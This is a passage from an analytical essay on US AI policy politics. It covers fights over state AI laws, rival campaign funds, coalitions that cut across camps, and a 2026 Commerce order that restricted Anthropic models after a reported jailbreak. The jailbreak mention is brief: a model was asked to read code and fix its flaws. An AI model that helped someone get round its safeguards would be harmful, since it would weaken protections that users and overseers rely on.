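### State laws and campaign money

The two sides opposed each other most clearly over state AI laws. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. They tried again that November by adding similar language to the annual defence bill, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold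 broadband money from states with "onerous" rules.

Justen describes the opponents as a "horseshoe coalition". The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon were on the same side as the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Bannon's part of the Republican base worries about jobs, child safety and traditional family and religious values. A journalist who called the whole coalition doomers would be wrong about what most of its members feared.

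By early 2026 each side had a political action committee for the midterm elections. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) reports that accelerationists, including leading investors in OpenAI, had put $100 million into Leading the Future, which backs candidates who want federal law to override state AI rules. Anthropic had put $20 million into its rival, Public First Action. These figures date from March, early in the campaign, and don't measure the effect of the money.

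This spending is good evidence for the two-camp picture, because donors with opposed views of AI funded opposing candidates. But both sides expected some rules, and the candidates were not choosing between a pause and a race. New York's law requires AI laboratories to have security protocols for severe risks such as bioterrorism, review their safety every year and undergo outside audits. The accelerationists wanted lighter national standards instead. Anthropic, which helped to write the laws in New York and California, was still building more powerful models.

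### Measures between a pause and a race

Describing the choice as "pause or race" can hide options that more people would accept. Suppose a legislature of 100 members has three options: pause AI development, require safety tests, or make no new rules. Twenty members prefer a pause, then testing, then no new rules, and 30 have the reverse order. The other 50 prefer testing, with a pause as the second choice for 20 of them and no new rules for 30. In a vote between only a pause and no new rules, no new rules would win 60 to 40, even though 70 members would rather have testing than no new rules.

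| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
| Pause or no new rules | No new rules wins, 60 to 40 |
| Testing or no new rules | Testing wins, 70 to 30 |
| Testing or a pause | Testing wins, 80 to 20 |

Testing beats both a pause and no new rules, but if members can vote only on a pause, the result will be no new rules. Whoever chooses the options put to a vote can therefore determine the result without changing anyone's opinion. The numbers in this example are invented, and real legislators would also disagree about who should run the tests and what should happen when a model fails.

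Testing has supporters on several sides. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. In June the Republican senator Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, urged the administration to value the centre's evaluations, arguing that its research strengthens American competitiveness. Another Republican, Representative Jay Obernolte, has called for a law making CAISI permanent, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. People can support testing because they fear extinction, want customers to trust American products, or want to know what Chinese models can do.

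Mandatory incident reporting also appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, wants companies to have to report serious incidents and governments to have the power to investigate them, because voluntary reports have "proven insufficient". Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology, also recommend mandatory reporting.

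Survey evidence supports the same conclusion but is less specific. Bao's and Pew's surveys found that even experts who are optimistic about AI tend to want more regulation, and most researchers in the London survey held the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects. The London result gives some support to legal liability, which would let victims make developers pay for harm, but a researcher could hold developers morally responsible and still oppose lawsuits. The large surveys did not ask whether respondents supported a particular reporting rule or liability law.

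General policy ideas often lose support once someone specifies the details. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, accepts that powerful AI poses real risks but opposes government vetting of new models. It argues that practitioners can develop standards through experience, and that licensing could become a barrier that protects established companies. The paper raises a serious objection to one way of testing models, but it does not argue for racing ahead regardless of risk.

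### When a vote has only two sides

Politics does force people into two groups on a particular vote, because a bill's supporters have to work together even if they want it for different reasons. Calling each side of that vote a camp does no harm, but the two-camp picture also implies that the same people will be together on the next vote.

DiMaggio and colleagues describe a society in which people vote by flipping a coin. Every vote would have two sides, but people's past votes would not help predict their next one. The AI risk debate is somewhere between that society and one with two fixed camps.

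| Question | In favour | Against or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced AI, 2023 | Altman, Matheny, Alstott | Clark, Raji |
| Overriding state AI laws, 2025–26 | Sacks, leading investors in OpenAI | Bannon, Hawley, Sanders, Warren, Anthropic |
| Strict limits on exporting AI chips to China | AI safety advocates, national security hawks | Sacks |
| Restricting Chinese models in the United States, 2026 | National security hawks | Sacks |

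Sacks opposed restrictions every time, so he is easy to predict. In July 2026 he argued that limits on Chinese models would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". AI safety advocates are also fairly predictable, at least on chips and state laws, but their allies are not. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour chip export controls, but the hawks want to limit China's military power and may have no view on whether AI could escape human control.

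People who share a goal can favor opposite policies. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China". Some argue that this requires strict export controls, while others would sell chips abroad so that the world depends on American technology. Advocates of regulation say it will build trust and speed up the use of AI, and their opponents say it will slow American companies down. A legislator who asks only whether an adviser wants to beat China will learn little about what that adviser recommends.

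### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, a government that had ridiculed fears about AI forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which is the hardest event to fit into the two-camp picture. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing advanced models and disclaimed any power to require licences. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

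Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls the action unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

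The immediate cause was a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on a Thursday, and the government imposed the controls the next evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

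Officials and outsiders explain the order differently. One reason was security, because the administration had worried since April about how well Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses. A White House official told Axios that innovation was the top priority "but our hands were tied". Another reason was mistrust. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. The company's allies say it never refused to fix the problem.

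Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the officials were not very frightened by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic. The haste of the order fits this explanation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order, though he said no such review was required.

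But a feud can't explain what happened to OpenAI. On June 26, the day Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, and had been discussing reviews of new models since at least May. Most likely, officials really were worried about hacking, and their dislike of Anthropic made their response harsher and quicker.

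Someone who had placed this administration in the accelerationist camp would not have predicted any of this. The best defence of the two-camp picture is that the policy changed because accelerationists lost control of it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks had stepped back from daily work and that his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, while Lutnick and Bessent gained influence.

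Lutnick's own conduct is the main difficulty for this explanation. When he renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. A year later he cited national security to restrict two of the most advanced models in the world. He held the same office both times, but the models' abilities and the government's relations with the company that made them had changed.

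The responses did not divide neatly either. Anthropic, which officials called a fearmonger, objected to a restriction on advanced AI, though it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set in law by Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, also proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. The Center fears that a president could use a secret system to reward friends and punish enemies.

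*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, agreed that the supposedly voluntary system amounted to licensing and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, Democrats in Congress questioned the legal basis, telling Lutnick that the order seemed to be a significant new use of export powers. These critics disagree about how much government involvement AI needs, but they all wanted clearer rules.

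Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying that his officials had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. In October Trump gave the post of AI czar, previously held by a venture capitalist, to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI.

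The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, pointed out in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to models from companies they like and models from companies they have called doomers.
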